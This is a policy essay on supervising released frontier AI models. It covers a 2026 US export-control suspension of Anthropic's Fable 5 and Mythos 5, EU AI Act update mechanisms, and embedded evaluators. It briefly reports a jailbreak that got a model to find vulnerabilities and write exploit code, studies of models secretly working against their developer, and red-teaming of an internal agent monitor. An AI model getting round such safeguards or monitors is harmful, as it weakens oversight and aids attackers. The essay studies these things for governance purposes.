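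The remaining option is to make the ability less useful to an attacker. If an open-weight model becomes good at hacking, an authority can warn the companies most exposed and help them use the best closed models to find and fix flaws. If the danger is biological, the authority can press companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen their orders more carefully. It can also warn the developers of other models. In a second fictional case from O'Brien and colleagues, people use a leaked model to break through another company's filters. That company shuts down its model, obtains a copy of the leaked one and uses it to train better defences before restoring service.

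All of these measures are slower than blocking an account. Published weights cannot be recalled, which is a good reason to require a larger safety margin before a developer releases them.

### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to a small group of trusted partners doing defensive security work. Three days later the US government took both off the market. They use the same underlying model, but Fable has much stronger safeguards against hacking. A person close to the company told Reuters that the US government had tested and approved Fable before its release (The Straits Times, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, 2026).

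The new information came from Amazon, whose researchers had found a jailbreak, a way around Fable's safeguards, and used it to make the model identify software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) confirms that the government issued its order after learning of this report.

It is less clear how the report led to the order. *Anthropic's Mythos Recall and the White House's Missing AI Safety Playbook* (Hendrix, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had raised concerns with the White House. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, later told Congress that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks, according to S&P Global (2026). *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness'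 triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026) reports that another official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to the concerns. The government has not published its evaluation.

The order reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm on 12 June. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the company needed a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, anywhere in the world. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), a law firm's analysis, says that Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply. The company couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut both models down for everyone.

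### The legal basis

Lutnick relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and the regulations under it. The letter cited 15 CFR 744.22, which lets the Commerce Department privately tell a company that it needs a licence because of a risk of use by foreign military intelligence. It also cited 50 USC 4817(b)(1), which allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security.

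Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) explains that the department regularly sends such private letters, for example to restrict sales of chip-making equipment to particular Chinese buyers. This one was unprecedented in its breadth because it covered every foreign national, including people in allied countries and Anthropic's own foreign employees.

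The main legal question is whether using a model counts as exporting it. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that it probably doesn't, because a user who sends a prompt gets a reply but never receives the model's weights, design or source code. The department had treated cloud computing as a service outside the rules, and its 2016 guidance held that potential access to technology does not count as receiving it. The department's position is stronger when foreign employees work directly with the weights.

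The government could reply that a competitor can collect enough of a model's answers to train its own model with similar abilities, a method called distillation that Anthropic itself has warned about. Harvard Law Review finds this reply unconvincing because, under the rules, giving a finished program to a foreign national in the United States does not count as an export, even though a skilled engineer could partly reconstruct its source code. A lawsuit filed on 23 June also challenged the department's reading.

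### How the suspension ended

The government had not published criteria for lifting the order. In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), a letter dated 18 June, four members of Congress from both parties asked Lutnick what the criteria were, who would decide, and whether other models had the same ability.

On 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to selected US organisations, over 100 of them according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). According to *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026), Lutnick wrote that "appropriate safeguards are in place", but he did not publish the standard he had applied.

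Lutnick lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access to Fable the next day, so some accounts say the suspension lasted 18 days and others say 19. According to Spencer Fane, Lutnick's letter said Anthropic had committed to look for security risks and address them, to work with the government on standards for releases, and to report malicious activity. He reserved the right to impose the licence requirement again if circumstances changed or the company broke its commitments.

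Anthropic also trained a new filter, which it says blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases. The filter also blocks harmless coding requests more often, and the product sends blocked requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic reports that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong. If the old safeguards were that strong, the case for the order looks weaker. But outsiders can't check the result, because the center no longer publishes its research.

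### Was the response proportionate?

The finding was real, since Anthropic confirmed that the technique worked, but it is doubtful that it revealed anything new. Anthropic reports that less capable models, including GPT-5.5 and China's Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one demonstration of an exploit. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this conclusion, but iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* reports that more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter backing the company's position.

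In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic argued that recalling a model over one narrow jailbreak would stop nearly all new releases if the same standard applied to every developer. It agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set out in law and based on technical facts.

There is a reasonable case for the government's caution. Officials had evidence that someone had bypassed the safeguards on a very capable model, and they couldn't immediately know how much the method would unlock. The model had been public for only three days, so fewer customers depended on it than would have a year later. If the method had unlocked everything Mythos could do, even a few days' delay might have caused serious harm.

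But this argument supports a short pause or a temporary block on security tasks better than a licence requirement for all foreigners. The jailbreak would have helped an American criminal just as much, and the order did not target American criminals. When Fable returned, foreigners could use it again, and neither side had announced a nationality check. The published terms therefore dealt with the jailbreak but did not explain how they resolved the stated concern about foreign military intelligence.

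The shutdown may also have made some defenders less safe. Hendrix notes that allied governments were already relying on Mythos to find flaws in critical systems. Dean Ball, a former adviser to the Trump administration, called the move "baffling" because the same administration had been willing to loosen controls on advanced chips for China.

Many of the other criticisms concern procedure. Kessler confirmed that the order had not gone through an interagency review and said that none was required. Spencer Fane notes that the final letter provided no right to a hearing or an appeal and set no criteria for another suspension. Customers had no say at any stage, although some had built their products on the models. Spencer Fane now advises them to cover sudden government shutdowns in their contracts and to have a replacement model ready.

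### A scale for judging jailbreaks

After the suspension, Anthropic began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a common way to score jailbreaks. Its draft has four criteria:

- how much ability the jailbreak adds beyond what existing tools provide;
- how many different harmful tasks it works for;
- how little effort an attacker needs to use it;
- how easily someone can discover or obtain it.

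As Anthropic describes it, the Amazon finding would score low for added ability and breadth. It might score high for ease of use, because the technique was essentially to ask the model to read a codebase and fix its flaws. If the final method added the four scores, a jailbreak that gives an attacker nothing new could still look moderately serious. It would make more sense to let the score for added ability limit the total.

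The proposal is voluntary, and the companies writing it also make the products that will be judged under it. But even an imperfect scale would have given the government and Anthropic specific points to debate in June.

### The law since June

Kessler told Congress in July that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". The bureau has since changed its rules without settling the dispute. An interim rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 restricts remote access to advanced chips, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). The rule also removes a Biden-era control on model weights, which the administration had already said it would not enforce.

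WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the bureau used to advise that providing computing capacity was not an export. It had also backed a bill on remote access, apparently because it thought it needed a change in the law to regulate such services. The new rule covers chips and the data centres that house them, not what people may ask a model. If the government wanted to suspend another model over a jailbreak, it would probably have to rely on the same disputed reading of the law.

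## Keeping rules, expertise and access up to date

When the US government wanted Fable and Mythos off the market, it used export law because Congress had never passed a law for the purpose. Even laws written for AI go out of date. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, 19 months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and lawmakers added the rules for general-purpose models only late in the negotiations. The Act entered into force in August 2024.

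An authority with good information about a model can still fall behind. Its rules may cover the wrong models, it may have too few people who can interpret a test result, or it may learn about a new ability months after the developer did.

### The evidence dilemma

Regulators also often lack evidence when they need it. *Trust but Verify* (2026), by Scott Singer, Marta Ziosi and 11 co-authors for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, describes this as an "evidence dilemma". Because AI changes so quickly, a government that acts early may lock in policies that don't work, while one that waits for more evidence may leave people exposed to serious risks.

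In the first weeks after users claim that a released model writes working malware, an authority may have little to go on except their posts. A year later it may have careful studies, but by then open-weight models may have the same ability.

Singer, Ziosi and their co-authors present California's SB 53 as a way to ease the dilemma. Companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, and public bodies check their claims. The checking is the weaker part so far, and the Carnegie authors acknowledge that California needs to strengthen its system for evaluating models.

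The dilemma is less severe when a rule is easy to correct. An authority that can fix a bad threshold in six months can reasonably set it on weaker evidence than one that must keep it for ten years. But a rule that is easy to correct is also easy to weaken, because companies that dislike it get more chances to lobby against it.

### Four ways to update a rule

The quickest formal way to update EU rules is a delegated act, a law that the Commission adopts itself within limits set by the original statute. Article 51 of the AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2025, requires the Commission to amend the compute threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art, for example because algorithms have improved. If the threshold were lowered, some models already on the market would presumably be above it. Article 52 allows the Commission to update the criteria for designating other models.

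Before adopting a delegated act, the Commission must consult experts from the member states. The European Parliament and the Council then have three months to object, and either can extend this by another three. Including drafting, a change would probably take six months to a year. Parliament and the Council can block the act but cannot rewrite it, so the Commission has a lot of influence over the details. This is a risk if the Commission is under pressure from industry or the US government, since raising the threshold would free some companies from the heaviest duties.

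A revision of the EU's code of practice could change much more, including how often developers must retest a released model. Article 56 asks the AI Office to encourage and facilitate reviews of the code but sets no deadline. The first version took nine months and involved more than a thousand participants (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026, *Regulating AI Agents*), but changing a few provisions should be faster.

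The risk of capture is greater here because the Act gives model providers the leading role in drafting. Gardhouse and colleagues report concerns that several leading US companies had privileged access near the end of the process and too much influence on the final text. Signing is voluntary, so a much stricter version might lose some of the 24 providers that had signed when they wrote. Meta had already refused. Martino Lena wants the next revision to include her public list of the judgement calls that developers make in testing. Companies might resist this less, since they would have to disclose their choices but could still decide for themselves.

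California's SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend every year, starting by 1 January 2027, whether and how to update its definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". The legislature has to pass a bill to change them. Ordinary bills take effect the following January, so a recommendation made in January 2027 would normally change the law in January 2028 at the earliest. By the earlier estimate, the frontier time horizon could grow eightfold over that year. The legislature could act faster with an urgency bill, which needs a two-thirds majority in each house.

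SB 813, a California bill from 2025, proposed letting private bodies set the standards. In an early version, the state's attorney general would approve these bodies for renewable three-year terms, and the bodies would certify AI models that met their standards. Certification would give developers some protection against lawsuits over injury or property damage. A related proposal, AB 1405, would require AI auditors to enrol with a state agency before carrying out audits required by state law, and would let people report misconduct by auditors. Enrolment would identify auditors to the public but would not prove their competence.

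A private certifier could revise its tests within weeks of a new scaffold making the old ones inadequate. However, if developers can choose their certifier, certifiers have a reason to be lenient. Credit-rating agencies had the same problem before the 2008 financial crisis, when the banks that sold risky securities also paid for the ratings. The problem could be worse in AI because certifiers would have so few clients. A certifier with five equally large clients would lose a fifth of its income if it failed one and that client left.

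There are also few organisations to approve. The Frontier Model Forum (2025) reported that few outside organisations could assess models rigorously and securely, and that no technical standards existed for testing frontier capabilities. Without such standards, the attorney general would struggle to tell a lenient certifier from one that merely used different methods.

| Route | Legal basis | Likely time for a change | Main risk |
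|---|---|---|---|
| Delegated act | AI Act, Articles 51, 52 and 97 | 6 to 12 months | Political pressure on the Commission |
| Revised code of practice | AI Act, Article 56 | Up to 9 months for a full rewrite, judging by the first version | Companies lead the drafting and can refuse to sign |
| California's annual review | SB 53, then a new bill | At least 12 months, unless urgent | The legislature ignores or dilutes the advice |
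| Approved private bodies | SB 813 and AB 1405, as proposed | Weeks | Certifiers compete by being lenient |

None of these routes allows a change as arbitrary as the June export order. A delegated act looks like the best compromise for the compute threshold, because elected bodies can still stop it. Test methods go out of date faster, so they belong in the Code.

### Staff, money and computing

Updating a rule takes people who understand what has changed. According to Gardhouse and colleagues, the AI Office had 125 staff in late 2025, short of its goal of 140. They worked in six units, some of which promote AI rather than regulate it. In July 2026 the EU announced that it would add 38 people to monitor AI companies, according to KIRO 7's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking*. The independent experts who led the Code's drafting had asked for 100 people in the AI safety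 unit alone and 200 to implement the whole Act.

| Organisation | Size | Base pay for senior technical staff |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | 125 staff in late 2025, with 38 more announced in July 2026 | $52,000 to $109,000 |
| UK AI Security Institute | Budget of about $80 million a year, going by AP's comparison with the US centre | $126,000 to $175,000 |
| US centre (CAISSI) | Budget of $10 million a year | No comparable figure |
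| METR | 30 staff | $200,000 to $340,000 |
| Leading AI companies' European offices | No comparable figure | $241,000 to $422,000, sometimes above $724,000 |

The pay figures are also from Gardhouse and colleagues, who took the companies' salaries from websites where employees report them. EU officials don't pay national income tax on their salaries, so the gap in take-home pay may be smaller than it looks. Still, an engineer choosing between Brussels and London would usually earn more at the British institute, which is also a public body. The AI Office also hires slowly, partly because it has to balance nationalities.

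The US centre's whole budget would pay for 29 to 50 people at METR's salaries, with nothing left for computing. METR needs its 30 staff to study mainly one kind of risk, the risk from AI agents. The UK institute has priority access to national supercomputers. It is unclear how the AI Office will get the computing it needs for its own tests.

Regulators, companies and think tanks also recruit from the same small group of experts. Since working on *Trust but Verify*, one author has moved to California's Office of Emergency Services, another has moved to Anthropic, and a member of its advisory group has joined OpenAI.

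### The scientific panel

The EU gets some of the expertise it lacks from a scientific panel of 60 independent experts, which Verdict reports is supporting the AI Office and national authorities. Under Article 90 of the AI Act, which took effect on 2 August 2026, the panel can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a general-purpose model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or belongs in the systemic-risk category. This power would be useful for monitoring released models.

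The panel can issue an alert about a model already on the market, even if no one has been hurt. For example, a panel member might read that a new scaffold lets a two-year-old model complete a long cyberattack. The panel could set out the facts and its reasons in an alert, and the AI Office could then request documents or evaluate the model. The Office would not have to do either, because the Act lets the Commission decide how to respond.

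The panel can also ask the Commission to request information from a provider. But its members are outside experts with other jobs, and they can't raise an alert about a result that a company has kept to itself. They are more likely to recognize the significance of published research than to discover something new.

Uuk reports that on 16 November 2026 the AI Office presented a review of recent technical developments to the Act's advisory forum, covering capabilities, incidents and the automation of AI research. Two days later the AI Board, which represents the member states, also heard a review of technological developments. These briefings give officials across the EU a shared picture of frontier AI, but that picture will start to go out of date before the Board's next meeting, probably in early March.

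### What periodic reports miss

*Regulating AI Agents* argues that this kind of periodic information is not enough. Agents get new tools and permissions and meet new situations after release, so a report that is accurate when a company files it can soon miss the most important facts. Gardhouse and colleagues add that the Code requires model evaluations to be "state of the art", a standard that the AI Office can't enforce if its knowledge of the field is out of date.

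The paper somewhat overstates how much the EU relies on reports made before release, since the Code also requires monitoring and updates afterwards. But the paper's criticism of periodic reporting is valid. In the earlier cyberattack example, the AI Office might have waited more than three months to hear about the finding.

Requiring more reports would be of limited help, because companies would still decide which findings to report. Gardhouse and colleagues want regulators to have a continuous view of how agents behave in practice, and they stress that this will take staff and technical infrastructure as well as new rules.

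### Bank supervisors and embedded evaluators

Banking regulators solve a similar problem by assigning staff permanently to particular companies. In 2014, the US Federal Reserve had teams of 15 to 20 people for each of the eight largest bank groups. Supervisors read frequent internal reports, question employees and choose which subjects to examine in depth. They have a legal right to the information and can order a bank to change its practices.

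If an AI supervisor met a developer's testing team every week and heard about each new finding at the next meeting, the information would be three or four days old on average. The supervisor might not need to work at the company's offices. British bank supervisors mostly work from their own, which suggests that the right to ask questions matters more than location.

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators continuing, employee-like access, citing bank supervision as a precedent. The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess models during training. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. The two companies have since taken different approaches.

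Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR had started work. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that the six-person team has office space, company computers and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. The team cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. Anthropic cannot veto the team's findings but can require redactions in narrow categories. METR can object to these redactions in public without revealing what Anthropic removed.

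Anthropic's other evaluators have less access. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation reviewing the company's assessment of chemical and biological risks, needs permission to publish.

OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company as promising "deep access", including to source code and training data, based on what each evaluation needs. The projects are narrow, though:

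- Apollo Research will have six people at OpenAI for four months, studying whether models could secretly work against the company.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards.
- Transluce will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's tests of whether models behave as intended, with a longer project planned for 2027.
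- Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers.

This falls short of what Altman pledged. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* points out that the assessors cannot read the company's internal chat and can speak only to certain staff, and that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that OpenAI can often approve individual team members. The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI, but readers can check these points against the published terms.

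| | Bank supervisors | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses them | The state | Anthropic | OpenAI |
| Duration | Permanent | Continuing, if Anthropic keeps its pledge | Four months |
| Publication | Most findings stay confidential | No veto; narrow redactions | Two reports; redactions of confidential information |
| Can order changes | Yes | No | No |

It is too early to say how much the embedded team at Anthropic has learned. METR published reviews of two parts of Anthropic's August risk report on 20 October and 5 November, but it had reviewed the company's earlier reports without an embedded team. Work at OpenAI shows that deeper access can produce unwelcome findings. One employee from METR and one from Redwood Research spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal agents and found several new weaknesses, which METR made public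 on 22 October.

A more basic limitation of these arrangements for post-deployment monitoring is that most of the work at OpenAI concerns how models behave during training and internal use, and a private evaluator that discovers a new ability in a released model has no general duty to tell a regulator. Regulators could ask companies to let their embedded evaluators contact them directly about urgent findings.

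Hungary wants public officials to do this work. In October 2026 it circulated a discussion paper proposing a Frontier AI Safety Team of EU experts who could join a company's work during development and testing. 444's *Tanács Zoltán* (2026) reports that the team could assess risks and, if necessary, slow or stop development of a dangerous model. Zoltán Tanács, Hungary's minister for science and technology, said on 1 December that companies' voluntary commitments were not enough. The proposal would probably need new legislation, because the AI Act gives the Commission no clear power over models still in development.

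### Would a standing presence work?

The objection that evaluators are too close to the companies has some merit. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is neither independent enough nor large enough for the role, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. It takes no payment for its evaluations, according to METR's *Featured Research*, but it depends on companies for access and free use of their models.

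Replacing METR with civil servants would remove the company's power to dismiss its own inspector. It would not prevent capture, because officials who spend years at a company may come to see things its way or hope for a job there. Banking regulators limit this in several ways, such as moving supervisors to a different bank every few years and making them wait before joining a company they supervised. A waiting period would be hard to combine with the AI Office's salaries, because one of the few attractions it can offer engineers is the prospect of a much better-paid job after a few years in Brussels. Comparing how several companies handle the same issue would be easier to introduce and would make unusually lenient treatment of one company easier to notice.

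Companies speak more freely to supervisors who keep what they hear confidential, but then outsiders can't tell whether the supervisors are doing their job. CNA reports that Anthropic and OpenAI both initially sought significant control over what evaluators could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets. Apollo's agreement with OpenAI partly solves this problem. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently, but it can say when OpenAI has refused to confirm something.

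The cost of supervision depends on the number of companies. Placing a team of 15 to 20 supervisors at each of six developers would take 90 to 120 people, more than half the AI Office's staff even after the July expansion. At METR's salaries, they would cost between $18 million and $41 million a year. Banks usually pay for their own supervision through fees, and AI developers could do the same.

More access also means more material to understand. The outside investigators of the Hugging Face breach had six days on site and so many records to review that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents. According to Mother Jones, one of the investigators, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. A permanent team would at least have time to learn how a company's systems work before an emergency.

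Every additional person with access could leak secrets or become a target for spies. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic withholds the design of its models because evaluators may also work for other companies. The METR team is also separate from METR's other staff, who can't see its work. Supervisors could reduce the risk further by examining models only on the developer's computers, so that the weights aren't copied elsewhere.

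On balance, there is a good case for stationing supervisors permanently at the few frontier companies, provided that a public authority chooses them and defines what they do. Their task should explicitly include models already on the market, because otherwise the newest model is likely to get all the attention.

### How far the comparison with medicines holds

Medicines regulation is often used as an example of how to monitor a product after release. A trial in which nobody suffers a side effect doesn't show that the true rate is zero, just as an AI model failing every attempt at a task doesn't show that it will never succeed. Even a trial with 3,000 patients could miss a side effect that harms one person in 1,000. Among a million users, that side effect would harm about 1,000 people.

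Regulators therefore keep collecting evidence after approval. In the United States, manufacturers must report serious and unexpected side effects within 15 days. Doctors and patients can report directly to the Food and Drug Administration, which searches insurance and medical records for patterns of harm. Since 2007 the agency has also been able to order new studies of drugs already on sale. Serious risks can emerge years after approval, as they did with Merck's painkiller Vioxx, which the company withdrew in 2004 after five years on the market when a trial found that it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes.

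AI regulators could copy drug regulators' independent sources of information and their power to order a new study. Doctors have no reason to protect a drug company, but many reports about AI models come from the developer or from customers who depend on it.

Drug monitoring can detect harm because similar harms happen to many people. But a dangerous ability in an AI model may exist for a year before anyone uses it, and its first use could be the catastrophe regulators wanted to prevent. There would be no earlier injuries to count, so regulators have to test for the ability directly.

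A drug's chemistry also stays the same, so a regulator can keep learning about one fixed product, even if doctors find new uses for it. An AI model can become more capable after release when someone publishes new software to use with it. Open-weight models are also harder to withdraw than drugs, because pharmacies can return their stock but nobody can collect every copy of a model.

The drug regulator also starts with better evidence. A company can't sell a new medicine until it has proved to the regulator that the medicine is safe and effective, so the regulator already has a detailed baseline. The AI Act requires no such approval, so monitoring after release has to make up for weaker evidence at the start. This is a reason to invest more in monitoring than the comparison with medicines would suggest.

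### Sharing between countries

The same models are on sale in the EU, the UK and the US, so what one authority discovers is usually relevant to the others. Much of what they exchange is already public, such as the British and American evaluations of open-weight models. In late 2024 the UK and US institutes also jointly tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. An international network of such institutes, founded that November with ten members including the EU, has run joint exercises to compare test methods.

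The most useful information is harder to share because Article 78 of the AI Act, in force since 2 August 2025, requires authorities to protect trade secrets and other confidential information they obtain under the Act. The Commission may exchange confidential information with regulators outside the EU if they have an agreement that guarantees adequate protection. Without one, the AI Office could not simply forward a developer's Model Report to British or American regulators.

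Authorities elsewhere also face obstacles to sharing information. The UK institute tests unreleased models under agreements with developers, who might stop cooperating if their secrets reached a foreign regulator with the power to fine them. The US government has classified its method for measuring hacking abilities, and California keeps companies' summaries of internal risks confidential. Several authorities could therefore test the same model without knowing that another already had the results they needed.

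They could still share a short warning that left out the secrets. It would name the model and version, describe the new ability in a sentence, and state roughly how much computing power the test used and how confident the testers were. The receiving authority could then run its own test or question the developer. For a biological or hacking risk, even a one-sentence description might help an attacker, so the warning would have to be sent through a secure channel.

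Incidents need a faster process, as the 84-day delay over Australia's Medicare portal showed. Calea Europeană's *UE are nevoie de un plan de intervenție în cazul incidentelor grave* reports that Hungary's October paper proposed a network of national contact points for when a company loses control of a model. Finland and Estonia have called for EU-wide measures to respond to serious incidents, and for an independent European capacity to evaluate the most advanced models. With that capacity, the EU would depend less on results that other governments may be unable to share.

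Broader agreements are at an early stage. According to Uuk, the Commission is pursuing the subject through the G7, the G20 and the United Nations, and civil society groups have asked EU leaders to support Canada's proposal for an international Technology Stability Board for AI. A treaty could take years to negotiate, so the Commission could start by negotiating confidentiality agreements with the UK and the US, which Article 78 already allows.
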